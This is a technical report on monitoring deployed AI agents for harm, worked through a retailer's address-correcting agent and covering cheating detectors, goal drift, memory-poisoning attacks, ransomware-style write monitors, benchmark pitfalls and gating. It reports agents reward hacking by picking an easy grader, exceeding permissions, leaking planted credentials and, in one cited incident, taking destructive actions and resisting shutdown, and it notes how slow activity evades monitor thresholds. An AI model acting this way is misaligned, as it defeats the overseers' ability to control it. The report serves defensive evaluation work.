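| Risk in the next action | Information used | Risky steps caught | Flags that are correct |
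|---|---|---:|---:|
| Any bad action | Activations | 20% | 52% |
| Any bad action | Entropy | 26% | 68% |
| Any bad action | Activations, entropy and context | 31% | 81% |
| Explicit cheating | Activations | 68% | 9% |
| Explicit cheating | Activations and entropy | 61% | 8% |
| Explicit cheating | Activations, entropy and context | 60% | 8% |

For bad actions in general, activations alone caught 20%, no better than flagging steps at random. Adding entropy and context helped considerably. For explicit cheating, activations alone were useful, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.6, and adding entropy and context slightly reduced the number of cases caught at this cut-off. On a measure that averages over all cut-offs, where guessing scores 0.025, activations alone scored 0.134, activations with entropy scored 0.156, and all three together scored 0.137. Context therefore added little or nothing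 to the detection of explicit cheating.

A strong internal signal did not always lead to cheating. The version trained only on reward hacking had the highest average signal score, 0.97, but chose the easy grader in 1% of steps. A version trained on a mixture averaged 0.89 and chose it in 22.5% of steps. A version trained on another mixture averaged 0.28 but cheated more often than the version trained on harmless examples, which averaged 0.50.

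By these rates, about three quarters of the 184 cheating steps came from a single version of the model, so the monitor may have succeeded partly by recognising that version. The signal also predicted cheating within that version, but the published figure is the best of several settings and is based on 39 cases. Results for two other model families were weaker or less complete, so an operator would have to retest the signal on its own model.

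### Why drift and harm can come apart

An agent often has to change its plan to keep pursuing the same goal. If a town renames its streets, the retailer's agent should stop correcting individual addresses and look up the new names first. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines drift as a temporary sub-goal coming to dominate the overall goal, and notes that each action may look reasonable by itself. Looking up street names for an hour is useful preparation, but it becomes drift if the agent does it all week without correcting any addresses.

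*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) allows for legitimate changes by comparing a run with a set of acceptable runs. Drift begins at the step after which the run no longer matches any of them. This is fairer than using one fixed plan, but a good solution missing from the set would still count as drift. An agent may return to the task for a few steps and then leave it again, so a monitor that samples single steps could miss the drift.

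Even real drift may do no damage. *DriftGuard* (2026) distinguishes action drift, a change in the agent's next action, from outcome drift, the effect on security and the task. An agent that chooses a different tool but still corrects the address shows action drift without outcome drift.

An agent can also do harm while it keeps its assigned goal. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined 600 runs in which agents exceeded their permissions. Three language models classified the first unauthorized step in each run, and by majority vote 97.4% of these steps served the assigned task. The models' raw agreement was 92.4%, but their agreement beyond chance was close to zero (kappa = 0.045) because they put almost every case in the same category. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that most of these steps served the task, but poor evidence about which ones did not.

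A drift signal can miss most harm because an agent can cause harm while still pursuing its assigned goal. For example, the retailer's agent might misread a column and overwrite records in bulk while trying to correct addresses. If the agent was still trying to correct addresses in 8 of 10 harmful runs, even a perfect drift detector would catch only the other 2.

### What a usable drift signal needs

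The retailer first needs a written reference goal, with a version number so that an authorised change does not count as drift. The goal should be specific, such as "Change an address only if the postal register supports the change, and send doubtful cases to a person", rather than "Correct the addresses". The goal should also cover work already done, for example by requiring the agent to reopen any address that it earlier marked as corrected without a lookup. Otherwise, the retailer could mistake an unclear instruction for drift, as with GPT-5-mini.

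A scoring rule then turns the goal into numbers. The retailer could measure drift through action as the share of addresses that the agent marks as corrected without a lookup, and drift through inaction as the share of known unchecked corrections that it leaves in place. Relying on a language model for the whole judgement would be risky. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), a model given three steps at a time caught 57.9% of 38 runs with a violation but also flagged 47.1% of 34 safe ones, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

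The retailer also needs a baseline that includes normal replanning. Suppose the agent skips the lookup for 2% of addresses in ordinary batches and 6% in batches with renamed streets. If it then skips 9% in another batch with renamed streets, the drift score should be 0.03, not 0.07. *Recursive Governance* (2026) sets its threshold from the variation among normal runs, and its monitor separated seven drifted agents from ten normal ones. But the agents were simulated and the planted drift was large, so the result is weak evidence about gradual changes in real agents.

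Finally, the retailer needs labelled cases of harmful drift. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) creates pairs of runs that are identical until one receives an instruction that changes its role or goal. Because the tester knows when the drift began, they can measure how long a monitor takes to detect it, as well as whether it does. *AgentDrift* (2026) labels the individual steps that an attacker's instruction corrupted, although its agents are simulated.

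The retailer would need someone to label runs for drift and check the resulting addresses against the postal register. The runs would have to include some with harmless replanning and some that caused harm with an unchanged goal. The retailer could then calculate how often a high drift score accompanies wrong addresses, and how many wrong addresses appear without a high score.

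## Experiments on memory and file writes

The retailer's other two risks, a large number of wrong postcodes and a false note in memory, both begin with a write. Writes are easier to record than goals, and a record of them can provide four signals: how often the agent writes, where it writes, what it writes, and how a stored item affects its later behaviour. Most experiments on bulk file changes come from research on ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. Experiments on AI agents have mainly tested how stored memories affect an agent's behaviour after it retrieves them.

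### Four signals and the risks they suit

Write frequency is the natural signal for mass corruption. If the agent misreads a column and changes every record in the customer table, writes per hour should jump. They would stay flat if the agent corrupted only the records it was going to change anyway.

Monitoring where the agent writes can detect changes outside its task. The retailer's agent has no reason to change the price list, so a single write there should trigger an alert. But the location of a write can't reveal a wrong postcode in a field the agent is supposed to correct.

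To find a false memory, the retailer has to check what the agent writes, because a single false note barely changes the count.

The effect on later behaviour matters most when a safety instruction disappears. Suppose the retailer tells the agent to refer doubtful addresses to a person, and the harness later condenses the conversation into a summary that omits this instruction. Every statement in the summary may still be true, so the retailer would discover the omission only by comparing the summary with the original instructions or by noticing that the agent no longer refers any addresses.

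### What ransomware detectors measure

Ransomware has to read a file, write an encrypted version and get rid of the original. Scaife, Carter and colleagues (2016), in *CryptoLock (and Drop It)*, used this to build CryptoDrop, which watches a user's document folders and gives each program a suspicion score. It looks for three main signs: a file changes type, the new version has no measurable similarity to the old one, and the program writes data with higher entropy than the data it reads. Entropy here measures how evenly the data uses the 256 possible byte values:

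e = Σ P(i) log₂(1 / P(i))

P(i) is the share of bytes with value i. The result runs from 0 to 8, and encrypted data comes close to 8. CryptoDrop also adds points when a program deletes many files, or reads many file types but writes few. It suspends the program when the score reaches 200, or sooner if all three main signs have appeared, and asks the user what to do.

Scaife and colleagues collected 2,663 suspected ransomware samples and discarded 2,171 that changed no files. They ran each of the other 492, from 14 ransomware families, on a virtual machine with 5,099 documents. CryptoDrop detected all 492. The median loss before the alert was 10 files, and the maximum was 33. One family caused greater losses than most because it attacked the smallest files first, and CryptoDrop cannot compare files under 512 bytes for similarity. When the researchers removed those files and reran one sample,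 the loss fell from 29 files to 7.

CryptoDrop also raised one false alarm in tests of 30 ordinary programs, on the compression tool 7-Zip. Two other programs show how little its score depends on the amount of writing. ImageMagick, an image editor, scored 0 after rotating 1,073 photos and saving each over the original, while Microsoft Excel scored 150 after saving one small workbook a few times.

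*DEFEAT* (Ahmed, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a recent successor, looks at the order of operations. Some ransomware reads a photo, writes the encrypted copy to a second file and deletes the photo, so the record of either file looks harmless by itself. DEFEAT groups all the events that concern one user file, turns their order into a graph, and clusters similar graphs so that an analyst can label a whole cluster at once.

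The test data came from 292 ransomware samples in 67 families and from 46 harmless programs. Among groups with a write and at least one read, deletion or renaming, DEFEAT flagged 19,681 of 19,988 from ransomware (98.5%) and 272 of 956 from harmless programs (28.5%). Ahmed and colleagues emphasise a false-alarm rate of 0.53%, calculated by dividing the same 272 false alarms by all 51,048 harmless groups, most of which look nothing like encryption.

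DEFEAT logged activity live but analyzed it later, so its claim to detect an attack at the first encrypted file remains untested. *ranDecepter* (2025) measured file losses using 1,134 ransomware samples from 30 families. It reports no false alarms, and no lost files for 895 samples that it caught during encryption, deletion or the delivery of a ransom note. Samples detected only by its entropy checks destroyed an average of seven files.

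ShieldFS, an older system, is the closest precedent for using write frequency as a signal. According to *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* (2025), ShieldFS learns how programs normally use files and flags strong deviations, such as a burst of small writes across many files. It then restores the files from saved copies. Ahmed and colleagues name two weaknesses of detectors that rely on frequency. These detectors need enough events to identify an attack, so several files are lost first, and an attacker who encrypts a few valuable files slowly may never reach the threshold.

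In the paper's comparison, two such detectors scored about 92% accuracy and DEFEAT scored 99.2%. But by the paper's counts, all but one of the 118,890 test groups are unseen ransomware, so these scores provide almost no information about false alarms.

### Why the results may not transfer to agents

These detectors work partly because most programs rarely change many of a user's files. The retailer's agent does so all day, so its activity resembles the 956 difficult groups more than the 51,048 ordinary ones. If DEFEAT's detection rate of 98.5% and false-alarm rate of 28.4% held for the agent, and 1 batch in 1,000 did harm, only about 1 alert in 290 would be correct.

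Unlike encryption, a wrong postcode hardly changes the file's type, entropy or similarity to its earlier version, because it has the same format and length as a correct one. If the database keeps all its customers in one file, a detector that counts changed files would count only one after ten thousand bad corrections.

CryptoDrop's score also accumulates for as long as a program runs. Ransomware usually reaches the threshold within seconds, but Excel reached three quarters of the threshold in one harmless session. An agent that runs for weeks could cross it through normal work. Resetting the score every hour would help, but Scaife and colleagues warn that any time window lets an attacker slow down to stay under the threshold.

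CryptoDrop cannot determine whether a user wants the changes it detects, so it prompts the user to confirm them. The retailer could require the same confirmation for bulk updates. It could also keep the old version of every record, as ShieldFS does, which would reduce the damage even if an alert came late.

### Decoys as a test of where an agent writes

Decoys are files or records that nobody has a reason to change. *CanCal* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses decoy files and the appearance of ransom notes to choose which programs to examine more closely. A second detector then checks those programs' file activity. In a long-running test, this second check cut the number of alerts from 3,192 to 750.

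CanCal runs on 3.32 million computers and stopped 61 ransomware attacks between March 2023 and April 2024. This is better evidence of practical value than a laboratory test, although some of the researchers work for the company that sells the product. CanCal's detection rate in this deployment can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many attacks it missed.

Decoys also cause false alarms. Wang and colleagues cite a four-week trial that had one false alarm for every 15 decoys. They calculate that, at the trial's ratio of alarms to user files, 1,000 computers with 100,000 files each would produce over 196,000 alarms a month.

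The retailer could add invented customers to its database and never include them in the agent's batches. If a share p of the records are decoys and a fault overwrites n records at random, the chance of hitting at least one decoy is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are decoys, a fault that overwrites 100 records would hit at least one decoy about 63% of the time, and a fault that overwrites 500 would hit one more than 99% of the time. These odds don't depend on the fault's speed, so decoys would also work against a slow fault that an hourly count could miss. But they would not detect wrong postcodes within the assigned batches, and a planned change to every record would trigger every decoy.

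### How accurate memories can cause harm

An agent's memory can cause harm even if every note in it is true. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant at a medical practice that stores notes about a diabetic patient. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant copies the first patient's details into its reply. A monitor that checked each note as the assistant wrote it would have found nothing wrong.

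To measure this risk, Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave office assistants a long series of harmless tasks and froze their memory after every 200. They tested each frozen memory with the same 40 requests, without saving the answers. Keeping the requests fixed was important because, in an earlier trial on emails from the energy company Enron, violations also rose for an agent with no memory as the emails themselves grew more sensitive.

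The experiment compared eight memory designs with an agent that had no memory. Some designs keep everything, some keep only recent items, and others summarise notes or arrange them in a tree. The tasks came from two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, with about 4,000 interactions each, and from real Enron mailboxes.

A violation counted as memory-caused only if a language model classified the reply as unsafe, the same agent without memory gave a safe reply, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved.

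In the invented workplaces, designs that searched widely through old notes reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while a design that favoured recent notes stayed mostly between 10% and 20%. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower, about 5% to 15%, but also tended to rise as memory grew. Most of the increase remained when the researchers shuffled the earlier tasks, so it came mainly from what had accumulated rather than its order. These rates overstate the risk in ordinary use because the researchers chose requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot run.

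The judge also overstated the rates. When people checked 855 pairs of replies, they confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations attributed to memory, though they found none that the procedure had missed. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such errors raise every rate equally and so cannot create an upward trend. But in their audit, the judge wrongly flagged about 17% of safe replies from agents with memory and only 5% of those from agents without it, so its errors may increase as memory fills up.

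A second experiment avoids this problem because it needs no judge. It used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work on a user's computer and keep their memory in text files. The researchers planted passwords and other credentials with unique values, and searched for those values in the agents' replies, the files they wrote and the log of their tool calls. Checking all three places mattered because an agent could keep a password out of its reply and still leak it into a file.

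Each agent attempted 20 developer tasks with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes in memory. Leaks became more common with more notes in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the unsafe behaviour. With GPT-5.4, the leak rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw. This difference of only four tasks is weak evidence of which platform is safer, but the consistent rise is good evidence that harmless notes can make an agent less careful.

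### Catching a bad memory when the agent retrieves it

A memory-caused violation requires a harmful retrieval because of how Al-Tawaha and colleagues define it. Let P = 1 if the agent retrieves at least one item that is relevant to the request but incompatible with a safe reply, and let U = 1 if a memory-caused violation follows. The unsafe content has to come from a retrieved item, so

U = 1 ⇒ P = 1

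A monitor that flagged every harmful retrieval and nothing else would therefore catch every violation of this kind before the agent began its reply. Some of its alerts would still be false, because an agent can retrieve another patient's notes and leave them out of the reply. If agents used only half of the harmful items they retrieved, half of the alerts would be false.

The monitor in the paper is meant to predict the violation itself. It identifies the people and facts in the request and in each retrieved item, then measures how well they match. It also uses each item's age and similarity to the request. If the monitor predicts a violation, the harness can drop the suspect items, have the agent answer without memory, or send the case for checking.

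The monitor caught 97.0% of violations in the medical practice and 98.4% in the registrar's office. It had the highest detection rate of the seven monitors compared, including two with detailed rules from American privacy law. But its F1 scores were 0.692 and 0.573, which imply that only about 54% and 40% of its alerts were correct.

Even those shares may be too high, because the alerts were scored against the judge's labels. People confirmed 62% of the judge's memory-caused violations in the medical data and 29% in the registrar data. If the same percentages apply to the alerts counted as correct, only about a third of all alerts in the medical data and an eighth in the registrar data pointed to real violations. The test requests were also more likely than ordinary ones to cause violations, so the share of correct alerts would probably fall further in normal use.

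How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a case is flagged. If the harness only discards a note and the agent can still answer, a false alarm does little harm. If an engineer had to read every flagged case, false alarms would take up a lot of time.

The high detection rate also applies only to harm that fits the definition. If an agent acts unsafely because a memory is missing, it has retrieved nothing harmful, so the violation is not counted.

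### Replaying a run without the suspect memory

*DriftGuard* tests a memory's effect more directly, by comparing what the agent does with and without it. Suppose the retailer's agent is about to correct an address and has retrieved four notes, one of which falsely states that the postal register is out of date. The method saves the state of the run at that point, then continues the run twice, once with the original notes and once with the suspect note neutralised. To neutralise a note, a language model rewrites it, removing the suspected harmful instruction but keeping any useful facts.

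The comparison produces four yes-or-no labels:

- whether the agent's next action changes
- whether a successful attack disappears
- whether a policy violation disappears
- whether a failed task now succeeds

Chance can also make two runs differ, so the researchers repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result for each label.

Running all these replays would take too long in live use. The researchers therefore run them in advance and train a smaller language model to predict the four labels from the task, the steps so far and the retrieved memories, all of which are known before the agent acts. A memory's risk score is the highest of the four predicted probabilities. In live use, the system rewrites every memory whose score reaches the threshold.

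The researchers tested the predictor on three sets of memory attacks and three agent models. For comparison, they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to rank the memories by risk, with and without worked examples. Claude Opus 5 with examples performed best of these. The table shows the results for agents running GPT-5.6 Luna at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The last column is calculated from the others.

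| Attack set | Memories that caused drift | Caught by Claude Opus 5 | Caught by *DriftGuard* | *DriftGuard* alerts that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 53% | 67% | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 56% | 73% | 46% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 40% | 55% | 19% |

The predictor did much worse without the earlier steps of the run, and worse still when those steps were out of order. Whether a note is dangerous therefore depends partly on when the agent uses it, which a check run when the agent writes the note cannot take into account.

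In live tests with three kinds of attack on three further sets of tasks, attacks succeeded 20% to 77% of the time with no defence and 3% to 6% with *DriftGuard*. A language model that checked only the content of retrieved memories for problems reduced the success rate to 9% to 20%. *DriftGuard* also raised the share of tasks agents completed, in one case from 11.5% to 56.1%. It added about 1.5 seconds per task, while replaying the runs live took roughly 20 times as long.

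These results concern memories that an attacker planted, and an agent's own mistakes may look different. The method also neutralises only one memory at a time. If two notes both state that the register is out of date, the agent might keep using old postcodes when only one is neutralised, and neither note would appear to cause the harm. The researchers acknowledge that their labels do not capture interactions between memories.

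### Instructions that disappear when context is condensed

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long run fills the window, the harness summarizes the earlier conversation, a step called compaction. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) warn in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that the summary may omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The agent would then continue its task without that limit, even though nobody attacked it and it never decided to disobey.

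Counting writes cannot detect whether a summary has dropped the instruction. If the harness condenses the conversation 20 times a day, it writes 20 summaries whether or not they keep the instruction, so the count has a likelihood ratio of 1. Location doesn't help either, because each summary is written to its usual place.

There is little evidence that this happens in practice. Li and colleagues cite an incident in which an agent took destructive actions and resisted shutdown after compaction had removed its user's constraints, but they don't report how often compaction drops such instructions. Their own tests of twelve models on four safety benchmarks didn't cover memory.

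Li and colleagues also cite a study in which models' refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% once their context exceeded 100,000 tokens. In this related problem, an instruction can lose its influence while it is still in the context. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the password leaks, which increased after only 20,000 tokens of harmless notes were added.

The retailer could compare each new summary with a fixed list of instructions it must contain, and have the harness restore any that are missing. This would catch an omission but not an instruction that the agent has begun to ignore. To detect that, the retailer could copy the session after compaction, give the copy a doubtful address and see whether the agent still refers the address to a person. The retailer would need to measure how often each check misses a missing or ignored instruction before relying on it.

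### Which signals have been tested against which risks

None of these experiments validates write frequency alone as a signal of harm by AI agents. The ransomware results support only the conclusion that software can stop bulk damage early when the damage changes files in a recognisable way, and the best-documented ransomware detectors rely on content or the order of operations.

| Signal | Risk | Closest test | Missing evidence |
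|---|---|---|---|
| How often the agent writes | Mass corruption | Ransomware detectors that learn normal file use | Any test of write frequency alone on AI agents |
| Where it writes | Writes outside the task | Decoy files for ransomware; planted passwords in agents' files and logs | Detection and false-alarm rates for agents' out-of-scope writes |
| What it writes | False memories | A language model that reads retrieved memories during planted attacks | Tests on agents' ordinary mistakes |
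| Effect on later behaviour | Lost safety instructions | Replays and retrieval monitors, but only for harmful memories that are present | A test in which compaction removes a known instruction |

The retailer can still use an hourly count as a simple alarm for sudden surges, but the 65% detection rate given earlier was calculated from invented numbers. To replace it with a measured rate, the retailer would have to plant column errors on ordinary days and count false alarms on days when the agent clears a large, harmless backlog.

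## Tests of detectors on known and planted failures

If the retailer plants column errors and counts the alerts, the usefulness of that count depends on how it set up the test. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 72 methods of detecting problems with AI agents and found that some of the best scores came from quirks in the test data.

### What a fair test needs

The retailer should write down its prediction and its threshold before the test. It might predict that its alert for mismatched postcodes will catch at least 95% of planted column errors and fire on at most 1% of harmless batches. The *CatchBench* researchers set a pass mark for early warnings and compared methods against it on two data sets. They planned the comparisons on one data set in advance, but planned those on the other after seeing the scores, so they call the latter exploratory.

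The tester also needs ground truth that does not come from the monitor or anything like it. For some agent configurations in *CatchBench*, two language models decided which permissions were unnecessary. When the same two models were scored as detectors against those labels, they got F1 scores of 0.824 and 0.955. A third model, which had not helped with the labelling, got 0.703. Part of this gap is automatic, because a permission counted as unnecessary only if both models had classed it that way, so neither could miss one. The retailer's monitor uses the postal register, so the tester's own list of planted errors is a better source of ground truth than the register alone.

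Harmless controls show whether the monitor responds to the fault or to something else. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) compares each planted fault with a fault-free run on the same input, and removes any labels or markers that would reveal the fault. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* planted errors in simulated financial audit documents and found 100 of them statistically indistinguishable from the clean baselines. Without the clean versions, ordinary alerts on the faulty documents could have been mistaken for detections. The retailer should include difficult cases in its controls, such as a batch from a town that has just renamed its streets, and set the highest acceptable false-alarm rate before seeing any results.

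A trivial baseline shows how much of its score a detector could get without any skill. On the *CatchBench* configurations, five security rules together barely beat a method that flags everything. The retailer could compare its monitor with a rule that flags every batch above a certain size.

Finally, other people should be able to rerun the test. *CatchBench* publishes its methods' predictions, so anyone can recompute the scores without paying for a model. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* reran the part on permissions in about a second and reproduced the output byte for byte. The two papers share a lead author, so a rerun by outsiders would be a stronger check.

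Published records also help people find scoring mistakes. In an earlier version of *CatchBench*, the program that read one model's answers discarded five of them because of spelling differences. One of the five covered a server with 622 permissions, and discarding it wrongly added 337 misses to the model's count. The correction raised the model's detection rate from 74% to 84%.

### What a monitor can know before, during and after a run

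*CatchBench* divides detection into three stages by the evidence available. Before a run, a monitor can read only the agent's configuration. During the run, it can read the steps so far, and afterwards it can read the whole record. A low score at any stage could come from a weak method or too little evidence, so Zhao and colleagues score each stage separately.

| When | Question | Data | Guessing or flagging everything | Best score |
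|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Before | Which permissions does the agent not need? | 1,187 configurations from six sources | F1 0.601 | 0.695 |
| During | Will the run fail? | 376 coding runs from SWE-Gym | AUC 0.483 | 0.818 |
| During | Will the run fail? | 660 customer-service runs from tau-bench | AUC 0.498 | 0.645 |
| After | Which step caused the failure? | 126 failed runs from Who&When | 12% correct | 45% correct |

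AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful run. A monitor that guesses has an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. An AUC of 0.818 means that the monitor correctly ranks about 82 of 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run, and 0.645 means about 64 or 65.

AUC does not measure how a monitor performs at a particular threshold. A monitor with an AUC of 0.818 could still have a poor detection rate at the false-alarm rate an operator can tolerate. AUC also does not account for the base rate. The researchers chose equal numbers of failed and successful SWE-Gym runs, although only about 8% of the runs in the original collection had succeeded, so the share of alerts that were correct in their sample would not carry over to other settings.

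The two early-warning scores are averages of results after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the run. The last point includes the finished run, so it gives no warning. The best method did almost as well on SWE-Gym after the first quarter, with an AUC of about 0.81. On tau-bench, no method reached the pass mark of 0.70 at any point.

Even the first-quarter result may overstate how well the monitors would work during a live run. Zhao and colleagues could mark the end of the first quarter only after a run had finished, because nobody knows a run's total length in advance. A quarter of a 40-step run is 10 steps and a quarter of an 80-step run is 20, so a monitor could infer the total length from the size of the excerpt, which it could not do live. This may have helped the monitors, because failed runs in the SWE-Gym data tend to be shorter. A model that used only run size, fitted with a flexible curve,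 scored 0.79 after the first quarter, close to the best method's 0.81.

GPT-5.5 reviewed failed runs after they ended, and in 45% of them it named the step that people had judged decisive. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so in 45% to 50% of failed runs across repeated trials. An investigator who relied on any of these models would start at the wrong step about half the time.

### Two high scores that came from the data

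In one of the six sources of configurations, the permission the agent needs always comes first, followed by the ones an attacker could misuse. A rule that ignores permission names and flags every permission except the first therefore found all 510 unnecessary permissions in that source's 340 configurations with no false alarms, for an F1 score of 1.000. The same rule scored 0.446 and 0.106 on two other sources.

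The held-out language model scored 0.990 on the first source. It may have judged the permissions correctly, but a score on this source cannot establish that, because the simpler rule also scored well.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether information about how an agent's steps depend on each other helps identify failed runs. Adding this information to run size raised the AUC by 0.147 on the finished SWE-Gym runs and by 0.046 on tau-bench.

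However, the first comparison assumed a straight-line relationship between run size and failure. Suppose that most runs under 20 steps fail and most longer ones succeed, no matter how long they are. A straight line fits this pattern badly, so another measure that also separates short runs from long ones seems to explain failures that run size could have explained.

When the researchers allowed for a curved relationship, the gain on SWE-Gym fell from 0.147 to −0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.026 to 0.015. There is therefore no evidence that the extra information helps on SWE-Gym, though a small benefit is possible. The gain on tau-bench barely changed, at 0.045. The researchers chose these comparisons after seeing the first results, so the tau-bench gain needs confirmation on new data.

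The retailer could make the same mistake if its tester planted all the column errors in small batches. A monitor might then score well by flagging small batches but miss the same error in a large one.

### Five conditions for planted faults

Zhao and colleagues also planted faults in real runs, because few labelled examples of the failures they wanted to study exist. One fault makes a step rely on an outdated version of a file. The other removes the link between a step and an earlier result it needs.

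One paper requires a set of planted faults to meet five conditions before any score on it counts as evidence. The paper's first set was made by editing the recorded links between steps in 188 successful coding runs. The second was made by changing a value in a tool call from tau-bench and then recomputing the links.

| Condition | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| The fault corresponds to a documented kind of agent failure | Met | Undetermined |
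| No rule can find the fault easily from traces of the planting alone | Failed | Undetermined |
| Faulty and clean runs look alike overall | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| The labels do not depend on any detector | Met | Met |
| People have confirmed that the planted faults are real faults | Not met | Not met |

The first set failed because of how the researchers had built the clean records. In those records, every step that uses a file links to the most recent earlier step that used the same file, and both kinds of planted fault break this pattern. A rule that looked only for the broken pattern found all 188 faults and flagged none of the 188 clean runs, so a perfect score on this set would be no evidence that a detector can find such faults in practice.

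The second set removes that giveaway by replacing a value, such as an identifier, with a real one of the same type from another run. The researchers ran six checks, each for a different trace of the editing, such as an unusual format or an unlikely position in the run, and all six performed close to chance.

That is reassuring only if the checks can detect a trace when there is one. Zhao and colleagues tested this by planting known traces, but had done so for only three of the six checks. Only 16 places, in 6 of the 660 runs, were suitable for planting the fault involving outdated information. Nobody had reviewed a sample of the planted faults in either set, so Zhao and colleagues give no weight to any result based on those faults.

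The retailer's tester could leave traces too. If a script plants false notes in the agent's memory at exactly midnight, a monitor tuned on those notes may learn to flag anything written at midnight. The tester should use the same script to plant true notes, so that any trace of the script appears in both groups. A rule that reads only the time and format of each note should then do no better than chance at telling the false notes from the true ones. An employee who knows the addresses could also check whether a sample of the false notes would mislead the agent.

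### How many planted cases are enough

Suppose the planted errors are sound and the monitor catches all of them. How strong a claim this supports depends on their number. If the monitor's true detection rate is d, the chance that it catches n independent cases without a miss is

dⁿ

A monitor with a detection rate of 95% would catch 59 cases in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, and a worse monitor would do so less often. If the monitor catches all 59, the retailer can therefore claim a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. To claim 99% with the same confidence, the retailer needs the monitor to catch 299 cases in a row, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. If the monitor misses even one case, the retailer needs considerably more cases to support either claim.

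| Detection rate claimed, at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no miss | Cases needed with one miss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

In the retailer's invented example from earlier, the monitor caught 18 of 20 planted column errors, or 90%. At 95% confidence, that result shows only that the monitor catches at least about 72% of such errors, which is not enough to support a claim that it catches at least 80% of bulk overwrites. The monitor also wrongly flagged 3 of 1,000 harmless batches, so at the same confidence level its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 0.8%.

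The retailer has to choose the number of cases beforehand and report every attempt. If it repeated the test with 59 new cases each time, a monitor with a 95% detection rate would have about an even chance of catching all 59 at least once in 14 attempts, so reporting only that result would be misleading.

The cases also have to be independent. If the tester plants the same swapped column in 59 similar batches, the monitor will probably catch all of them or none, so the 59 results provide little more evidence than one. The tau-bench runs have a milder form of this problem. Four different models attempted the same 165 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other, so the researchers calculate their uncertainty from the 165 tasks.

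Even with independent cases, the result covers only the kinds of error that the tester planted. Suppose 70% of real column errors are swapped columns, which the monitor catches 95% of the time, and the other 30% shift every address down by one row, which it never catches. Its real detection rate is then 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67%. Another thousand planted swaps would make the 95% estimate more certain, but to reveal the problem the retailer would have to plant shifted rows as well.

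### When a log can show that a response would have worked

Detection reduces harm only if the response comes in time. When the response is only to stop the agent, the retailer can often estimate how much harm it would have prevented from an old log that records the time of each write. In the invented figures earlier, an alert came at most 11 minutes after the first wrong write, and the engineer needed another 6 minutes to suspend the agent's access. Suppose a past column error produced 100 wrong postcodes a minute for an hour. Stopping the agent after 17 minutes would have left 1,700 wrong postcodes in the database and prevented the other 4,300.

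Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out when such a calculation is valid. They study gates, which are controls that read a monitor's risk score for each tool call and then let the call run, stop the agent, or refuse the call and let the agent try something else. To predict the effect of a new gate, they replay each logged run up to the first point where the new gate would have acted differently from the old one. Three things can happen:

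- **The gates never differ.** The outcome in the log is also the outcome under the new gate.
- **The new gate stops the run.** The log shows the harm done up to that point. The operator must decide in advance how to count a stopped run, for example as an unfinished task.
- **The new gate refuses a call and the run continues.** The agent would have acted on a refusal that it never received, so the log doesn't contain what happened next.

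In one example, the four steps of a run have risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate that stops the agent at any score above 0.94 would end the run at the third step, which would prevent harm at the fourth step but not at the second. If the log records only that harm occurred somewhere in the run, nobody can tell whether the gate would have helped, and more logs of the same kind would not settle the question.

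Zhao and colleagues used 300 logged runs of an agent that issues commands to a computer to bound how often harm would occur under a stopping gate. When the log included the timing of harm, they could certify that harm would occur in at most 6.4% of runs. Without the timing, the lowest bound they could certify was 15.9%.

The researchers needed new runs for gates that refuse a call and let the agent retry. They logged 7,200 runs with no gate in force and saved the state of the sandbox before each high-risk step. They restored those states and reran only the runs that a gate would have interrupted. They would approve a gate only if harm occurred in at most 25% of runs and the agent succeeded in at least 37%, allowing for sampling error. They also ran both gates live to check the predictions.

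| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs in which the gate would refuse a call | 14% | 41% |
| Runs with harm, from the log alone | 24% to 35% | 10% to 45% |
| Runs with harm, with reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Runs with harm, live | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision from the log alone | Undecided | Undecided |
| Decision with reruns | Reject | Approve |
| Decision from live runs | Reject | Approve |

The reruns led to the right decision for both gates, with about half as many calls to the agent as a live test would need to reach both decisions reliably. Some agents go on to do harm after a refusal. If the researchers had assumed that every refusal stopped the agent, they would have estimated harm under gate 1 at 24.5% and wrongly approved the gate.

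These predictions hold only if nothing else changes and the agent does not know about the gate. When the researchers announced a gate in the agent's instructions, the agent abandoned 181 of 400 runs, more than the replay had predicted. When they switched to a new model, it reproduced none of the 99 logged runs they tested, so the old log could not be used to predict the gate's effect on the new model. A retailer that upgrades its agent's model would need new runs before making claims about the response.

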